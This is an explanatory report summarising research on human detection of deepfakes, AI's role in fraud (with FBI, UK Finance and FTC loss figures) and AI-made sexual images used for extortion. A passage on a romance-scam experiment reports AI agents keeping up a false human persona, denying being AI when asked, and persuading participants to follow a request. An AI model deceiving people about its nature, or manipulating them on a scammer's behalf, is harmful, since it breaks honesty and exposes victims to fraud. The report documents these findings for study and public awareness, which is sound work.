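The meta-analysis the Report cites, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), is much broader, combining results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Results combined | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
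| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

A confidence interval is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data. Every interval in the table includes 50%, which is why Diel and colleagues describe people's performance as not significantly above chance. This does not mean that people were guessing, because the intervals also include other averages. For audio, the range runs from 38% to 83%. The abstract of the preprint, *As good as chance*, gives the same figures but describes performance more strongly, as "consistently at chance level".

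A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), combined 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. It concluded that people do perform above chance, but their average accuracy was 56.1%, less than one percentage point above the overall average in the older analysis. The choice between these descriptions therefore depends little on accuracy itself. Someone with this accuracy would make only about six more correct judgements per hundred than a coin toss.

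Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 / 1.64 = 0.39). This seems to conflict with the average accuracy of 55.5%, but the two figures would be compatible if the 39% mainly reflects performance on fakes and people tend to judge items to be real. For example, someone who recognised 39% of fakes and 72% of genuine items would have an accuracy of (39 + 72) / 2 = 55.5%.

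Other research also suggests that people tend to assume media is human-made. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), more than 3,000 participants judged most samples to be human-made, although half were AI-generated. Stockner and colleagues likewise found that people were more accurate at judging real faces than fake ones.

### Recent video generators

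Most of the studies in these averages used older generators. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, all without sound and about 8 to 12 seconds long. Participants identified 64% of the real clips correctly. Their accuracy on the AI clips depended on the method:

- 43% for clips that Google's Veo 3 generated from a written description
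- 49% for real footage that software had extended beyond the original frame
- 79% for still images that software had animated.

Participants took more than half of the Veo 3 clips for real footage, but the study used only six clips for each method, and its designers had chosen the best of several attempts. The subject of the clips also mattered, as participants mistook about half of the real nature scenes for AI. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their averages imply that participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time.

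*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted in November 2025 with 973 US adults. The AI videos came from Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney, and showed everyday scenes like those people might see while scrolling online. Each participant judged 18 silent videos from a set of 42. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the AI videos and 63.5% of the real ones. The smaller experiment also used Veo 3, so its 43% result may be due more to the six clips than to the model.

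Before the test, participants expected on average to get 62% right, which was almost exactly their actual average, but individuals judged themselves badly. The least accurate quarter predicted 59% and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter predicted 64% and got 82%. Some of this gap is due to luck. If everyone had been equally skilled, scores on 18 videos would still have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 14 that Xue and colleagues observed. A test this short is therefore a poor way to identify who is good at spotting fakes.

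Older participants were less accurate but did not rate their own ability correspondingly lower. Participants who used AI tools more, or rated their knowledge of AI more highly, were more accurate, unlike in most of the chat experiments. They also overestimated their ability more.

### Video with sound

Bengio and colleagues say that content combining video, audio and text seems easier to detect than text or audio alone, but they cite no study for this.

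The best evidence that people can recognise synthetic media comes from political speeches. Barrington and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthew Groh and others in which people distinguished fabricated speeches from real ones with at least 80% accuracy, but did worse when they had only the sound. Fake speeches may be easier to spot than other fakes, because most listeners know politicians' voices and views well and speeches have a distinctive rhythm. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers compared AI-generated clips with real clips made by ordinary users. They reliably identified the synthetic ones, and were most accurate when they had visual clues.

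*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) tested 195 people aged 21 to 40 on videos with sound. Each person judged two real videos and two deepfakes, all of public figures speaking. Accuracy was 72% for deepfakes and 79% for real videos, higher than in the experiments with silent clips. But the sound may not be the reason. The deepfakes were existing videos from sites such as YouTube, made with methods such as face swapping, and participants could ask themselves whether a well-known person would say such a thing.

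Chen and Goh also asked participants which clues they had used. In about 80% of judgements of deepfakes, people said they had combined what they saw, what they heard and what they already knew. Combining clues made no significant difference to their accuracy on deepfakes, though it seemed to help them recognise real videos.

There is also evidence against the Report's statement. Diel and colleagues found higher average accuracy for audio than for video, although the intervals are wide enough that the difference could be chance. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* reports 960 judgements of 96 videos, some with altered sound, pictures or both. Participants rarely doubted the authentic videos but missed many of the altered ones. Combining ten people's judgements of a video did not help when most of them had missed the same alteration. If someone changes only the sound of a real recording, the genuine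 picture may reassure viewers.

The statement is therefore reasonable for videos of famous people, but there is little evidence for it when the videos show strangers or private individuals. None of these experiments tested a live video call from someone the viewer knew.

| Experiment | Participants | Material | Correct on fakes | Correct on real items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Voices | 61% | 67% |
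| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Silent video, three methods | 57% | 64% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Silent video, everyday scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Chen and Goh | 195 | Video with sound, public figures | 72% | 79% |

### Skill with faces

Super-recognisers are exceptionally good at remembering and comparing faces. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are also better at spotting AI-generated faces. The artificial faces came from StyleGAN3, which uses an older method than the noise-removing image generators. Its developers trained one network to produce faces and a second to tell them from real photographs, until the first network's faces were convincing.

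When participants saw one face at a time, super-recognisers identified 41% of the artificial faces, and two groups of people with ordinary ability identified 31% and 30%. In a separate test, participants had to choose the artificial face from a pair containing one real and one artificial face. Super-recognisers chose correctly 54% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The other groups chose correctly only 42% of the time, so they mistook the real face for the artificial one more often than not. A general habit of answering "real" cannot explain this hyperrealism because, as in the three-party Turing test, participants had to choose between the two.

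Super-recognisers may have a useful advantage over other people, but this does not make them reliable. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), from the University of New South Wales, similarly reports that super-recognisers were modestly better on average at spotting AI faces, but that some people with ordinary ability outperformed some super-recognisers.

### Training

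Gray and colleagues gave new groups about five minutes of training. Participants saw typical flaws in artificial faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then practised on ten faces with feedback. Afterwards, super-recognisers identified 64% of the artificial faces, and ordinary participants identified 51%.

For ordinary participants the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the training also made them more likely to call any face artificial. Once this is corrected for, their accuracy rose from below chance to about chance. After training, ordinary participants were right 48% of the time in the side-by-side test, while super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, clearly better than guessing. Participants took the tests straight after the training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

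Training people to look for flaws also becomes less useful as generators improve, and a fraudster can discard any picture with an obvious mistake. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues instead taught people to use their overall impression of a face. The Australian National University says the training worked in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), which is illustrated with StyleGAN3 faces. Pictures from newer generators may give a different impression.

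Diel and colleagues calculated an average accuracy of 65% (confidence interval 55% to 74%) for experiments that tried to help participants, which is above chance. Some of these experiments trained people, some gave them advice from AI software, and others exaggerated the distortions in deepfakes to make them easier to see, so the average does not measure the effect of training alone. For still faces, Stockner and colleagues found an average of 62% with various kinds of help.

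Training seems to have helped people less with recognising synthetic voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

### The Report's four pictures

Bengio and colleagues used four models to make their four pictures of a talk on cell division: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (March 2022), DALL-E 3 (October 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), and Google's Nano Banana Pro (November 2025).

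The series is only an illustration, because it has one picture per model and nobody tested whether viewers took the pictures for photographs. The prompt also describes an invented person, whereas most of the crimes in section 2.1.1 require a likeness of a real one. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* used ChatGPT and DALL-E to make new pictures of celebrities, and found that people could not reliably tell them from photographs even when they knew the face.

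A fall in people's accuracy over the same period is harder to show. Gray and colleagues note that super-recognisers performed above chance in an earlier study with StyleGAN2 faces, but at chance with StyleGAN3. But average accuracy in the 2023 survey across countries did not exceed 60% for any medium, while participants in the study by Xue and colleagues reached 62.5% with much newer video generators. These comparisons mix different participants and materials. For text, Zhao and colleagues kept the task the same while the model changed, and accuracy fell. None of the voice, image or video experiments described here tested different models on the same task.

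### Detection in everyday life

As in the chat experiments, most participants knew they were looking for fakes, and Barrington and colleagues point out that people may pay less attention to a voice in real life. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) found that people's eyes move differently when they are trying to judge whether a video is fake than when they are simply watching it.

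Test conditions also favoured the participants. Participants in the experiments with celebrity pictures and StyleGAN3 faces had to use a computer instead of a phone. The voice clips had a sample rate of 44 kHz, which preserves more detail than an ordinary telephone line, so a phone call could hide some of the flaws that revealed the clones. A fraudster can also invent an emergency, which leaves the victim little time to think about how the caller sounds.

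People who are on guard against fake videos can also doubt real ones. In an experiment in *seeing is not believing*, 100 people watched short videos in two phases. Those who first saw clearly labelled AI videos had more doubts about the human-made videos that followed than people who had seen only human-made ones. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers thought an unaltered video had been digitally altered.

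Wrongly suspecting genuine voices is a bigger problem in everyday life than in experiments, because about half of the items in a typical experiment are fake, while very few phone calls are. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 calls use a cloned voice. Someone as accurate as the average listener in the second voice experiment would catch 6 of the 10 clones but wrongly suspect about 323 of the 990 genuine callers. It is impractical to treat a third of callers as impostors, so people have good reason to trust voices by default, which benefits fraudsters.

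In other respects, the experiments may make people look more vulnerable than they are. The voice clips lasted a few seconds, and the listeners had never met the speakers. A parent knows how their child talks and what the child is likely to ask for, and can ask about something only the two of them would know. The parent can also hang up and call the child's usual number, which works however good the clone is.

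## How is AI used in fraud, and how much money is lost to it?

Fraudsters use AI mainly to write and translate messages, keep conversations going and imitate people their victims trust. People who reported online crime to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2025 lost $20.9 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Complaints that mention AI account for $893 million of that, or 4.3%. AI's real share could be larger or smaller, because the FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI, and victims often cannot tell whether a fraudster used it.

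### What AI adds at each stage of a scam

In most scams, the fraudster finds a target, makes contact, gains the target's trust, often by posing as someone else, and then obtains a payment. This can take minutes in a fake call from a bank, or months in a romance-investment scam, in which a supposed friend or lover persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency scheme.

The most detailed account of how criminals use AI in these longer scams is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in them and five victims, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.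 The study came out in December 2025, just too late for the Report, which relies instead on a 2025 study of romance fraud from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

Fraudsters need to know who has money and who might trust them. AI can gather and summarise public information about a person, which used to take a human researcher some time. But workers in the compounds still learned most of what they needed to know by asking the targets themselves. In the first few conversations, they had to find out a target's age, job, family circumstances and investment experience, and the team then decided whether the person was worth pursuing.

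AI makes a scammer's first contact with a target easier and more convincing. In a December 2024 public warning cited by the Report, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, the FBI said that criminals use AI to write messages faster, fill fake social media profiles with text and pictures, and avoid language mistakes that might alert a target. Some of the insiders described trials in which a model wrote many different versions of an opening message, but fewer than 35% of those asked about AI reported this kind of automation.

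The insiders reported much heavier use of AI in building trust. Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish drafts to suit the invented character, translate messages into languages they did not speak, and suggest replies based on the conversation so far. They then copied the results into the chat. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

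Impersonation is the most publicized stage. Workers in the compounds routinely used face-swapping software in brief video calls to reassure targets that the person in the profile pictures was real. The FBI's 2024 warning also describes scammers cloning a relative's voice to fake an emergency and using fake video of company executives and police officers.

AI seems to help scammers least at the payment stage. Once a target trusted the invented friend, the low-level worker had to hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who persuaded the victim to invest through a fake trading site. Insiders said this stage was too important to automate, since a mistake could waste weeks of work.

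None of the insiders described a scam run entirely by AI. The main reason they gave was that forced labour was still cheaper than the fees AI companies charge for automated access to their models. That could change as prices fall or as police close more compounds. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, mostly by text and from scripts. Gressel and colleagues conclude that software could take over much of this work. Other compounds may be organised differently.

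Another of the Report's sources, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), sorted about 200 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Imitating or altering a real person's likeness was among the most common tactics, and most cases required little technical skill. Among the insiders, by contrast, unremarkable uses were at least as common as dramatic ones. News reports are likely to favour dramatic cases, since a deepfake of an executive makes a better story than a well-translated text message.

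### The Arup video call

The best-known corporate case cost Arup, a British engineering firm, HK$200 million (about US$25 million). In January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing.

The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues, all of whom looked and sounded right. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. The employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first message, when checking with head office.

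Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Police believed the fraudsters had made the fake footage in advance from existing recordings of staff. The people on screen asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. They hardly conversed, so the fraudsters may not have needed a deepfake that could respond to unexpected questions.

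Besides staging the video call, the fraudsters knew whom to contact and whose orders that person would follow, and they kept in touch by message afterward. But the fake meeting overcame the employee's correct suspicion of the written request, so AI made a clear difference to the outcome in this case. It is rarely possible to establish this.

### A call in a daughter's voice

In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she thought was her 15-year-old daughter sobbing and asking for help. A man then said he had the girl and demanded $1 million, which he later lowered to $50,000.

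DeStefano was at a dance studio, and another mother there called the emergency services, who said the call to DeStefano resembled a known scam that uses cloned voices. DeStefano's husband then confirmed the girl was safe with him on a skiing trip. DeStefano paid nothing, and described the call to a US Senate subcommittee that June.

She was certain that she had heard her daughter, but this doesn't establish that the voice was cloned, because a frightened parent might also mistake a crying stranger for their child. Investigators cannot compare the voice with the daughter's without a recording, and most people who report such calls don't have one either.

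Victims report losing little money this way compared with other fraud. The FBI puts 2025 losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of all AI-related losses reported to the agency. This figure does not measure the fear that the calls cause, including to people like DeStefano who pay nothing.

### Experiments with phishing emails

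*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI can write phishing emails as well as people can. Spear phishing targets a particular person, using details that make the message seem relevant to them.

The researchers split 101 participants into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email, and recorded how many people clicked the link.

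| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, not personalised | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person checking and improving it | 56% |

The AI tool searched for public information about each participant, built a profile and wrote an email tailored to it. The tool found accurate and useful information for 88% of participants and built an inaccurate profile for 4%.

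With about 25 people in each group, the 54% for AI has a margin of error of around ±20 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that personalised AI emails work better than generic ones, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between AI and human experts. The gap between 12% and 54% doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than people, since the human experts achieved the same result. AI lowers the cost of personalised emails, which criminals used to reserve for valuable targets because each one took a person's time. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the number of targets is large.

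A click also doesn't usually cause a loss by itself, because the victim must still enter a password or make a payment. Click rates vary widely with the participants and the emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them.

### A week of conversation with an AI partner

Romance scams depend on a relationship, whereas phishing needs only one successful message. Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on WhatsApp to test whether AI could sustain such a relationship. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each of them would chat with two partners. They did not say that one partner was an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with support from GPT-4o.

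Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. Participants chatted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. The AI agent delayed its replies, made small typing errors and sometimes started a conversation itself. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the request to invest.

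Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% (ten people) did as the AI asked and 18% (four people) did as the human asked. Participants also rated the AI higher than the human for emotional trust and connection, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. They rated it as more reliable too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Six more people complied with the AI's request than with the human's. How often chance alone would produce a gap this large depends on how many people complied with both requests. It would happen about 3% of the time if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 11% of the time if two of those four refused the AI.

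The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were recruited from a university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, and would probably do better. An AI that replies attentively all day may well outperform a person who is doing a job, but the experiment does not show that it would outperform an experienced scammer.

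The result is limited as evidence about real fraud for several other reasons. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, the participants had agreed to talk every day, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. On the other hand, real scammers have far longer than a week, and they choose targets who seem lonely or trusting.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, much better than the students did against GPT-4o in the five-minute Turing test. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because participants could now reinterpret oddities they had excused at the time. The signs were apparently there during the conversations, but participants who believed they were making a friend had little reason to look for them. One participant asked the AI partner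 directly whether it was using AI to answer, and accepted its denial.

The researchers also tested whether the models would disclose that they were AI when asked. They gave three commercial models the agent's instructions, which told them to keep up a human persona, and asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

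Automatic filters did no better at recognising the conversations as scams. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-scam dialogues through three moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The tools flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of them, always for an irrelevant reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. Meta's tool caught nearly all of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain open threats. In the early stages of a romance scam, the messages are kind and ordinary, and the senior specialist who later asks for the money may use a different system.

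### AI-related losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and classed 22,364 of them (2.2%) as AI-related. The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, compared with $20,699 across all complaints, so they account for a larger share of the money lost than of the complaints.

Investment fraud is responsible for most of that difference, and for 71% of the AI-related losses.

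| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
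| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The total covers every kind of online crime, including extortion and stolen data. The FBI puts losses to fraud alone at $17.7 billion. Even if all AI-related losses came from fraud, they would make up about 5% of that amount.

Business email compromise covers frauds like the one against Arup, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to get a payment from a business. Only 135 AI-related complaints were in this category, and their losses totaled $30 million. One more case the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that total, so a single fraud could account for a large change from one year to the next.

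Losses are also a poor measure of some AI-assisted crimes. The FBI says that some job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to get into a company's computer network. Any damage they do there might never be recorded as a loss to employment fraud.

People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the AI-related losses. They also account for 37% of losses to online crime as a whole, so in these figures their share of AI-related losses is not unusually high.

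The crime types the FBI lists account for about 13,500 AI-related complaints and $799 million in losses, which leaves nearly 9,000 complaints and $95 million unassigned, so some of the shares in the table may be slightly too low.

### How the FBI decides that a complaint involves AI

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it refers to artificial intelligence. The agency uses this label for tracking, in addition to recording the type of crime. IC3 analysts review some complaints and add such labels, but the definition does not require proof that the fraudster used AI.

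As a result, the $893 million could include frauds in which AI was only the bait. Someone who lost money to a fake AI trading program would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand. Such schemes are common enough that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, has sued several companies over false claims about AI. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) describes these lawsuits, some of which concern AI products that supposedly make money for their buyers. This kind of bait is most useful in investment fraud, which also accounts for most of the AI-related losses.

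Many scams that use AI also don't get the label. The insiders' accounts suggest that scammers routinely translated their messages with ChatGPT, which victims had no way of knowing. For investment fraud, the FBI attributes the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion partly to victims who do not realise that AI was involved.

The 4.3% is therefore best read as the share of losses in which someone noticed or suspected AI, or was promised it. Nobody has measured how many of these frauds would have failed without AI. The FBI's comparison tables for older complainants have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, because the agency did not yet record the label, so the 2025 figures cannot show a trend.

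### Losses in the UK

British banks classify fraud by how the payment was made and what story the victim believed. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Of this, £703 million was unauthorised fraud, such as purchases with stolen card details, and £576 million was authorised fraud, in which the fraudster tricks the account holder into making the payment.

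Losses to authorised fraud, which persuasion and impersonation make possible, rose by 19%. UK Finance sorts this fraud into eight types of scam, but it doesn't define them by the technology used, so the share involving AI cannot be calculated. However, losses rose for some types and fell for others, which gives some indirect evidence about AI's role.

| Type of authorised fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
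|---|---|---|
| Investment | £221.5 million | +40% |
| Purchase of goods that never arrive | £118.1 million | +20% |
| Advance fee | £58.4 million | +65% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £55.5 million | −18% |
| Fake or altered invoice | £41.3 million | −4% |
| Romance | £39.2 million | +23% |
| Impersonation of other organisations | £36.9 million | −1% |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | £5.6 million | −53% |

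British victims lost £5.6 million to impersonation of chief executives in 2025, less than half the previous total, across 197 cases that averaged about £28,000 each. Losses should have risen if deepfakes of executives had become a common way to rob British companies. The Arup fraud alone cost more than three times the 2025 total, but it isn't in the British figures because the money left from Hong Kong.

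Some of the scams that grew rely on long conversations. Romance fraud averaged 9.7 payments per case, which UK Finance takes as a sign that criminals build trust over time and start with small amounts. This fits the insiders' description of AI as a tool for keeping up a relationship.

Other explanations fit equally well. Banks can warn customers when the name on an account does not match the intended recipient, which helps against impostors who redirect a payment but does little for someone who intends to pay a fraudster for a fake investment. UK Finance also credits publicity campaigns for the fall in police and bank impersonation. Victims of investment fraud can take years to realise they were defrauded, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from frauds that began well before then.

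In the report's second foreword, the companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that criminals use AI to write convincing impersonation scams and use deepfakes to get past identity checks when opening accounts. They do not say how often this happens. Both companies sell products that detect such fraud.

### Losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission

American consumers made 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and put their losses at $15.9 billion, according to the FTC. Adding this total to the FBI's would count some reports twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's IC3. The FTC groups reports by type of scam, payment method and how the fraudster made contact, but again not by whether AI was used.

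Investment scams cost the most here too, at $7.9 billion, about half the total. Impostor scams were reported most often, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. The FTC (2026) says that losses to people posing as businesses rose from $866 million in 2024 to nearly $1 billion, and losses to people posing as government officials rose from $789 million to about $920 million.

Impersonation losses rose in the United States in the same year that they fell in Britain. Criminals in both countries can use the same AI tools, so the tools alone cannot explain the difference. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. The figures also come from different sources. UK Finance collects confirmed cases from banks, while the FTC collects reports from the public and other organisations.

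### International estimates

International police bodies describe a much larger role for AI than the American complaint figures show. INTERPOL (2026) announced in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. In the announcement, INTERPOL does not explain how it measured profit or decided which frauds were AI-enhanced. Even if the ratio is correct, AI may not be the cause, because the largest and most successful criminal groups can also best afford new tools and specialists.

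INTERPOL also says that AI agents are capable of planning and carrying out a complete fraud campaign by themselves. The insiders in Southeast Asia, describing how AI was actually used, spoke of people using it to work faster, but their accounts run only to 2025.

Europol, the EU's police agency, likewise described AI as a driver of online fraud in its 2025 assessment of organised crime. Such assessments draw on police intelligence, which may reveal methods that victims never see, but they do not include the counts needed to calculate AI's share of losses.

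Estimates of worldwide fraud losses vary widely. INTERPOL's assessment cites "one estimate" of $442 billion for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. The foreword to the UK Finance report gives Nasdaq Verafin's figure for the same year as £430 billion, which is well over $500 billion. The gap between these figures is several times the total losses reported to the FBI. Multiplying either figure by the FBI's 4.3% would not give a sensible global estimate of AI-related fraud, because American complaints may not be typical of the world.

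INTERPOL surveyed 36 African member countries and linked AI to more than half of cybercrime there. Losses have risen from $192 million to $484 million since 2024, which INTERPOL attributes mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen login details and automated manipulation. In the FBI's figures, 2.2% of complaints are AI-related. Criminals in Africa may use AI more than those in the US, but these figures cannot show how large any difference is, because INTERPOL's is based on countries' survey answers and the FBI's on what individual complaints mention.

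## How is synthetic content used for extortion and to damage reputations?

A blackmailer with an image generator can threaten someone who has never taken or sent an intimate picture, because an ordinary photo from social media is enough to make a fake one. Police and child-protection organisations in the US and Canada say offenders now do this, but figures on how often vary widely. About 2% of the extortion complaints the FBI received in 2025 mention AI, while 41% of the young victims in an Australian survey said the material used against them was digitally manipulated. The evidence on reputational sabotage consists mostly of individual cases.

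### Blackmail without a real picture

In the older form of sextortion, the offender first has to obtain a real image. According to the FBI, offenders usually pose as someone of the victim's age who wants a relationship, or offer something of value, and make their threat once they have a picture. People who refused to send one used to be fairly safe. But *Generative AI (GAI)*, a web page from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes cases in which a child refused and the offender then made an AI image of that child and used it to demand real ones.

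The FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, a June 2023 alert cited in the Report, was an early official warning. Since April 2023, more victims had been reporting fakes made from pictures they had posted online, sent on request or shown in a video chat. The offenders typically demanded money, gift cards or real sexual images. A victim who sends real images gives the offender more material for threats. The alert does not include the number of people who reported such fakes.

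Extortion with faked nude images is older than today's image generators. Cybertip.ca, Canada's tipline for online child sexual exploitation, had already warned of offenders who superimposed a young person's face on a nude photo or video and demanded money. AI has made this easier, and the tipline says it is becoming more common. *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) reports that, in October 2026, the tipline said offenders were increasingly not trying to coax a real image out of a teenager first, and often needed only a profile picture.

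In Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025), Fallon McNulty of NCMEC describes scammers who contact children they have never spoken to, send them an AI-made sexual image and tell them, "No one is going to believe this isn't you." The threat is plausible because AI images can fool even people who know the face, so a victim's friends and relatives may not realize the image is fake.

Criminals still use real images as well as fakes. In August 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were breaking into the social media accounts of adults and children to steal intimate pictures, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users* (2026). This suggests that fakes do not always work as well as real images.

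### Who is targeted and what offenders demand

The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, with real and fake images counted together. About 64,000 of the victims gave their age.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
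| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People in their twenties complained most often, but the average loss per complaint rose steadily with age, probably because older people have more money to take. These averages include people who paid nothing. Losses are an especially poor measure of harm to teenagers, because teenagers have little money and many offenders want pictures from them instead.

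According to Cybertip.ca, offenders overwhelmingly demand money from boys and more often demand further sexual images from girls. The most detailed survey evidence comes from *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024. Of these, 220 (11.3%) said someone had at some point threatened to share an intimate image of them unless they met a demand. Offenders demanded money from about half of these victims and more intimate material from 44%.

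Young women and young men in the survey reported similar rates of sextortion, 12.1% and 10.1%. But earlier studies cited by Wolbers and colleagues found that 90% to 100% of sextortion reports to tiplines come from boys. Relying on tipline reports alone would therefore miss many girls, perhaps because those threatened by a partner or by someone demanding more pictures are less likely to contact a tipline.

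Some offenders target adults for their wealth or position. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered sextortion scam targets high-profile Israelis and Americans* describes a scheme that uses manipulated video calls against rich people. Israeli security experts say the scheme has spread from the United States. In November 2024, more than 100 public servants in Singapore, including five ministers, received emails demanding US$50,000 in cryptocurrency. The senders threatened to release compromising videos, and the faces in their pictures appeared to come from public sources such as LinkedIn. The senders did not have to befriend the targets first, so they could threaten all of them at once.

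### How much extortion involves AI

The FBI recorded 89,129 extortion complaints of all kinds in 2025, of which 1,764 (2.0%) mentioned AI. Losses in the complaints mentioning AI were $2.9 million, out of $122 million for all extortion. Even if all 1,764 concerned sexual images, they would equal only 2.4% of the year's sextortion complaints.

The FBI's AI label probably covers a larger share of fake nudes than of AI-assisted frauds, because people who have never posed for such a picture know it is fake. But victims may describe the picture as "edited" or "photoshopped" in their complaints without mentioning AI, and shame keeps many from complaining at all.

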